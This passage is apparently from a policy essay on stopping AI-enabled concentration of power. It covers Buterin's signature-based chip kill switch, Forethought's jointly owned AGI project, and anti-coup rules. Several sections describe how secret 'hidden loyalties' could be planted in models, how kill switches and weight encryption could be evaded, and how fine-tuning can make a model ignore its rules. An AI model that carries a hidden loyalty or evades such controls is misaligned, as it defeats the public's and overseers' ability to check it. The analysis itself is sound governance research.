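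According to *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, Verdon argues that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation or technical design can concentrate it. The strongest e/acc criticism, according to the article, is about hardware. Buterin's allies want to use blockchains, shared records that no single party controls, to give many people a say over AI. But a vote recorded on a blockchain doesn't change who owns the chips. The article doesn't quote Verdon on this point, so the argument may be as much the writer's as Verdon's.

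The article also raises two practical problems. Decisions by online vote can take weeks, while AI companies move quickly. Votes usually depend on how many digital tokens someone owns, so a rich AI company could buy influence over the body meant to restrain it.

This is a serious objection to governing AI through blockchains but a weak one to most of d/acc, because defences such as air filters work no matter who owns the data centres. It is a stronger objection to open models, because anyone who downloads one still needs chips to run it, and far more chips to train a better one. Networks such as Akash, which let people rent out spare computing power, make better use of existing chips but don't add to the supply.

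Competition, Verdon's remedy, can spread power only if the competitors can buy hardware, and faster progress may help the companies that already own most of it. The article notes that the internet spread information widely for a time, until a few platforms regained control. High profits might attract new chipmakers in the long run, as an e/acc supporter could argue, but they may arrive too late to stop a lead that compounds within months.

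### A company a year ahead

The hardest case for both safeguards is a company that has a much better model and doesn't release it. Suppose its closest rivals are twelve months behind, and open models are four months behind those rivals, so sixteen months behind the company. Suppose also that the company uses the new model only internally, for research, business strategy and finding flaws in software.

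A legal right to publish weights wouldn't help here, because the company doesn't want to publish them. Customers can choose an open model, but it is sixteen months older. Howard's rules on use would apply only if the law counted internal use. His requirement to disclose connections to sensitive infrastructure wouldn't cover a model that designs its successor inside the company's own data centre. Howard predicted that others would try to steal such a model. Theft might end the monopoly, but a foreign government or a criminal group would get the model before the public did.

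Konwinski's commons would help somewhat more. Its researchers might notice that the company was progressing unusually fast, and they would know what to look for if a court or legislature gave them access. Without that access, they couldn't inspect the model, and their budget would be too small to build an equal one.

The Manhattan Institute proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law, so that they can cooperate on security, if they commit to a regular schedule of open releases once independent evaluators have judged the models safe. This might work if several companies have similar capabilities, but a company a year ahead has less need to cooperate with its rivals and could decline. The released models are also meant to be good enough to compete with China's but safe enough to publish, so the most dangerous ones would probably stay private.

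A government could instead force the company to publish the weights. The company would immediately lose its lead in models, though it would keep its chips, its staff and what it had learned. But attackers would gain sixteen months of progress at the same time as hospitals and software makers, which would have had no time to prepare. Giving defenders access first would reduce the danger, but the government or the company would choose who those defenders were.

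Defences that don't depend on knowing the attack would hold up best. An air filter removes a virus no matter which model designed it, and software with a sound proof of security resists a clever attacker as well as an ordinary one, at least in the parts the proof covers. Defences that rely on finding flaws before the attacker does would do much worse, because the defenders' tools would be more than a year older than the attacker's. Toner's buffer would also shrink or disappear, since nobody outside would know there was anything to prepare for.

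The company could also gain power without attacking anyone, by using its advantage to win customers, influence legislators and sell the government systems that officials come to depend on. Filters and encryption offer no protection against that. To stop it in time, somebody outside would have to know what model the company had and be able to make the company share it or limit what its own staff did with it. That requires legal power over AI developers, which many supporters of openness hoped to avoid.

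## Ways to divide control over restricted AI

A single office with legal power over AI developers would have the kind of authority that Belrose and Howard fear, but that power could be divided. For example, several bodies might have to agree before anyone could run AI at scale, or several countries might jointly own the leading project. How well such a division works depends on who could override it and what happens if one party cheats or leaves.

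### Buterin's chip switch

If making people liable for harm proved too weak, Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by roughly 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of preparation in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacency. In January 2025 he outlined a way to do it:

1. Manufacturers build a trusted security chip into new industrial-scale AI hardware, but not into consumer devices.
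2. The hardware keeps running only if it receives three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties.
3. The same signatures work for every device, so nobody can approve one machine without approving them all.
4. If any signature is missing, all the hardware stops.

The bodies therefore couldn't use the switch against one company or country, and a government would find it hard to exempt its own army. Buterin thinks a law ordering data centres to shut down would be much more likely to end up with such exemptions. He also prefers equal limits to a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States race to a decisive advantage and then force China to accept a cap on its hardware.

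The switch shuts AI down unless all three bodies sign, so any one of them can stop AI alone. Suppose each body has a 0.1% chance of failing to sign in any week because of a cyber attack or a political quarrel. The chance of at least one unintended shutdown in a year is then about 14%. If two signatures were enough, that chance would fall to about 0.02%, but two bodies could then keep AI running despite the third's warnings. Requiring all three signatures also lets any one body demand concessions by threatening not to sign.

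A shutdown would also stop useful work. The hardwired pause would let businesses keep the AI they already have, but this switch would also cut off hospitals and people using AI to fix security flaws. The three bodies might therefore wait until very late to use it.

It would also take years to become effective, because existing hardware doesn't contain the security chip. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite, and every new chip had the switch, today's chips would make up 10% of the total after about two years and 1% after almost four. Governments would have to require the switch well before they expected to need it.

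Someone who evaded the switch could gain a great deal from a pause, and the deeper the pause, the larger the advantage. If a state secretly controls 5% of the world's computing power on chips that ignore the signatures, and a pause cuts everyone else's computing power by 99%, the state has about five times as much as the rest of the world combined. With a 90% cut, it has roughly a third of the total.

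Buterin suggests random inspections to catch this kind of cheating. They might work in countries that admit inspectors, but the signatures can't be used to punish a country that doesn't, because withholding one would stop everybody who had complied. Coinlive reports that one user objected that a cut this large was naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting, but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult. Enforcing the rule at the chip factories looks more promising, but it would again strengthen the governments that host them.

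Buterin calls the switch a stopgap. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today, and he doesn't want the switch in laptops. He thinks people would resist extending it to laptops because going online every week for a signature would be a nuisance.

### Intelsat and a jointly owned project

Several countries could also share control by owning the leading AI project together. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, examines Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, as a precedent. The United States had the technology to build the network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which imposing a system on other countries would have spoiled. It also needed those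 countries to reserve radio frequencies and accept ground stations.

Under the interim agreements of 1964, votes depended on use, initially estimated from international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed some European votes. If members disagreed after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5% for certain decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches. European countries could therefore delay these decisions but not block them permanently. Forethought reports that, in practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

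The allies accepted these terms partly because the agreements promised a renegotiation. The renegotiated terms took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%. The American company COMSAT also had to hand over management of the system. The United States had expected to lose influence, but it cared most about early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use.

MacAskill later adapted this model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He published it as a work in progress and expected many of the details to be wrong.

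| | Intelsat's interim agreements | The proposed AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| American share | 60.1% of votes, never below 50.5% | 52% |
| Important decisions | American votes plus 12.5%, or 8.5% for some after 60 days | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founding members |
| Who does the technical work | Outside companies, under contract | One or more AI companies, under contract |
| When the terms change | Talks began in 1969 and new terms took effect in 1973 | Within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner |

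The suggested founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All members would ban frontier training outside the project. Forethought explains that the design aims to give other countries real influence over a few decisions and let the United States run the project day to day.

The project would restrict AI development everywhere else, but it would not necessarily slow AI development overall. Forethought's plan includes training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times as large as would otherwise happen. MacAskill is willing to accept AGI arriving sooner because he thinks a developer with a monopoly could stop for a few months at the most dangerous stage.

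### How the votes would work

Major decisions include deploying a model, publishing its weights and setting its basic aims. With nine founders, at least six would have to agree, so any four could block a decision. This rule matters more than the two-thirds vote, because the United States could reach two-thirds alone. It would hold 52% of the project's equity, the other founders 15% and countries in good standing 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only the shares that carry votes, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5%.

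The draft treaty attached to Forethought's plan omits the requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree. Under that wording, the United States might be able to make even major decisions alone. The draft's list of major decisions also doesn't include using a model inside the project to speed up AI research. Unless such use counted as deployment, a simple American majority could approve it.

MacAskill thinks a coalition is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member would demand checks on the others and few leaders of democracies want to be dictators. Suppose, for illustration, that each of nine leaders has a 10% chance of wanting to rule without opposition. If one leader decides alone, there is a 10% chance that the decision-maker wants this. If the leaders' ambitions are independent, the chance that six or more want it is below 0.01%. The real figure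 would be higher, since one political movement can win elections in several allied countries. The low figure also applies only to decisions that need the other founders' agreement, and the United States could make most decisions without them.

### If a member of the project defects

Forethought's plan focuses especially on the risk of the United States taking over the project once it has AGI. Half of the project's data centres would be on American soil, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part of them. At least two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

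These measures protect a stored model better than a running one. The chips in a data centre need usable weights to run a model, so a government that seized the building might be able to extract the weights, unless the hardware could hide them from whoever physically held it. The government might also disconnect the kill switch before anyone abroad used it. The United States would still have the companies' staff and everything they had learned. In their 2025 paper, MacAskill and Hadshar left open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member that gained a decisive advantage.

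A smaller country that trained a large model without permission would lose its good standing and be shut out of AI-related trade. Countries in good standing would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of its equity and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. These terms might be enough for a country with no prospect of building AGI, but they would be less persuasive to China, which could expect to build its own. Under Forethought's plan, China could join but not as a founder, on the assumption that the United States would refuse to have it as one. MacAskill concedes that leaving most of the world's population out of the founding group is unjust.

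The timing of the renegotiation could be a more serious weakness. In the 1960s, all parties expected America's lead in satellites to shrink, so its allies could count on better terms later. If a lead in AI compounds, America would be stronger at the second negotiation than at the first. Its allies' best bargaining tool is their role in the chip supply chain, and Forethought notes that America would depend less on that supply chain once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. Allies who want a lasting say should therefore insist on permanent voting rules at the start, even if this slows the negotiations.

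### One Western project or several

A joint project could have better checks than an American government project and still concentrate more power than several competing companies. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Tom Davidson conclude that merging Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They stress that they are very uncertain.

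They consider three main benefits of a merger and find a complication in each:

- Western companies would stop racing one another. But regulation could also restrain them, and competition gives companies reasons to scrutinise rivals' systems and publish safety research.
- Pooling the West's chips might increase its lead over China, leaving it more time to slow down later. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a government that had merged its companies to beat China might find it politically hard to pause.
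- Thieves would have fewer security systems to attack. But a single project would be a more valuable target, so the attacks might come earlier and be more serious.

The effect on everyone outside the project is clearer. A project without competitors has little reason to share its best AI, so the public would probably get weaker AI, later and at a higher price. The project would also have closer ties to the government, because a president with limited time could supervise one project much more closely than five.

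Hadshar and Davidson consider ways to imitate competition under a single project. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. However, a company that stops selling its best product loses money even if no one enforces a rule, but a single project could drop its policy of sharing. Forethought had seen no plan that explained what would make such a project respect the checks on its power once that power was enormous.

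MacAskill is more favourable to centralisation. He tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, but one of his main doubts, when he compares it with well-regulated private companies, is that it could concentrate power. Much of the disagreement depends on how valuable a pause near AGI would be. Only a developer with a large lead can stop for several months without being overtaken, and a merger is one way to create that lead.

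### Rules for the people who run AI

Even if companies are kept separate, the head of one could still misuse its AI. Forethought's report on coups recommends that developers prohibit such misuse in their model specs, documents that guide a model's training and describe how it should behave. Models would have to follow the law and refuse to help anyone bypass a project's security or insert a hidden loyalty into another model. Inserting a hidden loyalty needs a separate rule because it may not be illegal.

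Contracts between AI companies and governments could limit both parties. For example, a company could build restrictions into the AI it supplied to an army, and the army could demand audits in return. Forethought thinks contracts are a promising way to divide influence because they are relatively easy to arrange. A general couldn't remove a restriction that the company enforced technically. But a government can compel companies, so a contract protects the public from a head of state only if the courts will defend it.

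Refusals alone would miss some attempts at a coup, because some of the steps involved also have legitimate uses. Lobbying is legal, for example, and people look for flaws in software to fix them. Forethought therefore wants companies to log how people use their models and review each user's activity across many sessions, taking the user's job into account. An executive who asks for one legal analysis of emergency powers may have an ordinary reason, but if he asks for fifty and also looks for flaws in military networks, somebody should investigate.

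To look for hidden loyalties, auditors would ideally have access to the model's internal workings, the training data, the training code and a detailed history of changes to the code. A company could also compute a digital fingerprint of the weights immediately after training and store it in several places. Any later tampering with the weights would change the fingerprint, but the fingerprint wouldn't reveal a loyalty that somebody added earlier. Different teams should therefore control different stages of development, and several people should review all the code.

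Ordinary research leaves a gap in these defences. Technical staff often fine-tune models, or train them further, which can produce a model that ignores its original rules. A senior researcher could therefore have a legitimate reason to do what a plotter would need to do. Forethought says more research is needed on how to defend against this.

Forethought recommends that armies use several independent suppliers and a command structure in which no single person controls enough AI to stage a coup. If an army buys its robots in equal numbers from three companies, and one company's robots are secretly loyal to a plotter, the plotter gets a third of the force instead of all of it. Past coups have succeeded with less than that, so the other two-thirds would also need to be able to respond quickly and to receive their orders through someone the plotter didn't control.

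### Who should have which abilities

Forethought would not make every ability public. It suggests different levels of access:

- Strategy and general intellectual work should usually be available to everyone. If that were too dangerous, the developer's staff, auditors and representatives of all political parties should still have them.
- Hacking abilities should go first to people who secure critical systems, while several parties monitor their use.
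- AI that does AI research should be available to the project's employees and to auditors, so that nobody can create a hidden loyalty that others lack the tools to find.
- Several government bodies should oversee AI that designs weapons, but few people should have it.

The risk of a coup is highest when only one person or body has a dangerous AI ability. Giving it to nobody would be safer, but only if nobody can get around the safeguards, because a lone insider who did would be the only one to have it. Sharing it with a monitored group makes theft and misuse somewhat more likely, but gives other people the means to notice and resist a plot.

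Forethought admits that a powerful leader could dismantle many of these protections. It hopes they would at least prevent an easy opportunity for a coup, since some leaders might never consider a coup otherwise. It also argues that powerful people have a reason to support the rules now, while none of them knows who would end up in charge. This reason weakens once one company or politician expects to win, so the rules would have to be in place before AI could meaningfully help with a coup.

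### Evaluators inside the companies

Audits and logs protect the public only if somebody outside the company sees the results. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work on its premises, and OpenAI promised the same. Such evaluators could learn about a model months before its release. They could also see models that a company never intends to release, including those that build its next generation of AI.

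Outsiders need more than a presence inside the company. By Forethought's standard, they need to know what the models can do, who uses them, for what purpose and with how much computing power. They also need enough access to check what the company tells them. An evaluator who only tests a finished model for dangerous answers might never learn that the chief executive has a version without safeguards.

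The evaluators must also be able to warn someone. Forethought proposes sharing information with officials, expert bodies and legislators from all major parties, even when it is too secret to publish. A company could ignore evaluators who reported only to it, while evaluators who reported only to the president's staff could help the government gain control of the company. Reporting to several bodies makes both outcomes less likely.

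If the arrangement rests on a voluntary promise, the company can end it. If it did so publicly, other people would at least know and could respond. But it could also keep the evaluators and quietly exclude them from the most sensitive projects. A law could guarantee the evaluators' access and protect them from dismissal, but it would then need to limit the power of the officials who appointed them.

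### Pope's limits on regulators

Pope's proposals from the 2023 debate are aimed at those officials. He wanted to confine regulators to narrow safety questions and set rules against using AI regulation for ideological or political purposes, with clear oversight and a right of appeal. He also proposed a separate office to suggest how policies could better protect people's autonomy.

He also proposed limits on what anyone could do with AI. A "right to refuse simulation" would let people forbid others from building models that imitate them, which would make it harder to work out how to manipulate them. Countries would ban their own governments from using AI for mass censorship or control and oppose such uses abroad.

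These rules would divide power between the regulator, the courts and the people affected. Suppose a regulator blocks a newspaper's AI, citing safety. Under a narrow law, the newspaper could ask a court to examine the measurements behind the decision. If the law also allowed the regulator to judge whether a use was "appropriate", the court would have much less to examine. A hostile legislature could still change the law, but only openly.

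Pope's proposals would do less against a government that had already stopped obeying its courts. Violations would also be hard to detect, because someone could simulate a politician on a private server without the politician knowing.

He also wanted to prevent long-lasting, extreme gaps between the AI available to the public and the AI available to political elites, security services and the wealthy. This is compatible with restricting access for a short period, but somebody has to make sure that the restriction ends.

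### Models that only some people may use

Developers have begun to restrict access in this way. In 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions from most users. These restrictions resemble Forethought's advice to give defenders hacking abilities first, and they could provide the adaptation buffer that Toner wants.

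The developer still controls the model under such a scheme. It chooses which organisations to protect first, it can withdraw their access, and its own staff can keep using the model. A bank that gets access can repair its software months before a competitor that doesn't. An independent panel with published criteria could make the choice fairer, and a fixed date for wider release would limit how long the advantage lasts, but neither would affect the developer's own use of the model.

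If a government chooses the users instead, it gains influence over both the developer and its customers. In an essay that Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog in June, the policy analyst Dean Ball objected that a developer has only a short time to earn high profits from a model before competitors catch up, and that every week of delay uses up some of that time. He added that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access".

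By Epoch AI's measure, open models catch up with the best closed ones after about four months on average. If high profits last that long, a month of restricted access takes up a quarter of the developer's most profitable period. A long restriction might therefore need public money, which would make the developer more dependent on the government and bring it closer to the single project that Hadshar and Davidson warned about. For most abilities, a developer's wish to sell widely helps to spread power, and restricting only hacking abilities would preserve much of that incentive.

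### Howard's rule for the leading developer

In a Twitter thread that Willison (2026) quoted on 10 June, Jeremy Howard suggested that the company with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else gets access to it. This is almost the reverse of a limited release. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing and that the rule would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power.

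Reece (2026) says the thread is about Fable, one of Anthropic's Claude models. Howard complained that Anthropic was doing the opposite by using its best model for frontier research and saying it would sabotage others who tried. The complaint about sabotage seems to refer to the policy Konwinski criticised. Anthropic's reversal of that policy didn't stop it from using its own model for research.

In the passage Willison quotes, Howard says he would rather open up self-improving AI and democratise it as much as possible than slow AI research down. But he argues that a company that calls for a slowdown while it has the best model should make sure that it can't use that model either.

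His claim that the frontier would stop is too strong. The leader could continue its research with people and older models, and a rival could use the best model to overtake it. Suppose Alpha starts at level 12 and Beta at level 6, and a developer advances one level a month without the best model's help and two with it. After six months, they would be here:

| Rule for Alpha's best model | Alpha | Beta |
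|---|---|---|
| Only Alpha uses it | 24 | 12 |
| Both use it | 24 | 18 |
| Only Beta uses it for research | 18 | 18 |

In this example, Howard's rule slows the frontier from 24 to 18 but doesn't stop it. It affects the gap more, which disappears instead of doubling. From then on, any developer that moved ahead would have to stop using its best model for research, while the others could use that model to catch up. The rule therefore protects better against one dominant company than against dangerous AI.

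The waiting period that Amodei later proposed is weaker in this respect, because the developer wouldn't have to share the model during the wait and could use it afterwards.

The rule could also discourage companies from trying to lead, because the winner would have to help its competitors. Some might welcome this because it could slow the race. But giving everyone access to the best model would let people use it for hacking, unless the developer removed its hacking abilities or limited access to researchers, whom someone would have to vet.

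The leading company would also have a strong reason to get around the rule. It could keep its best model secret, let another company take first place in the public ranking, and use the secret model for research without breaking the rule as Howard stated it. To prevent this, the ranking would have to include unreleased models, and evaluators would have to see which models the company's researchers were using.
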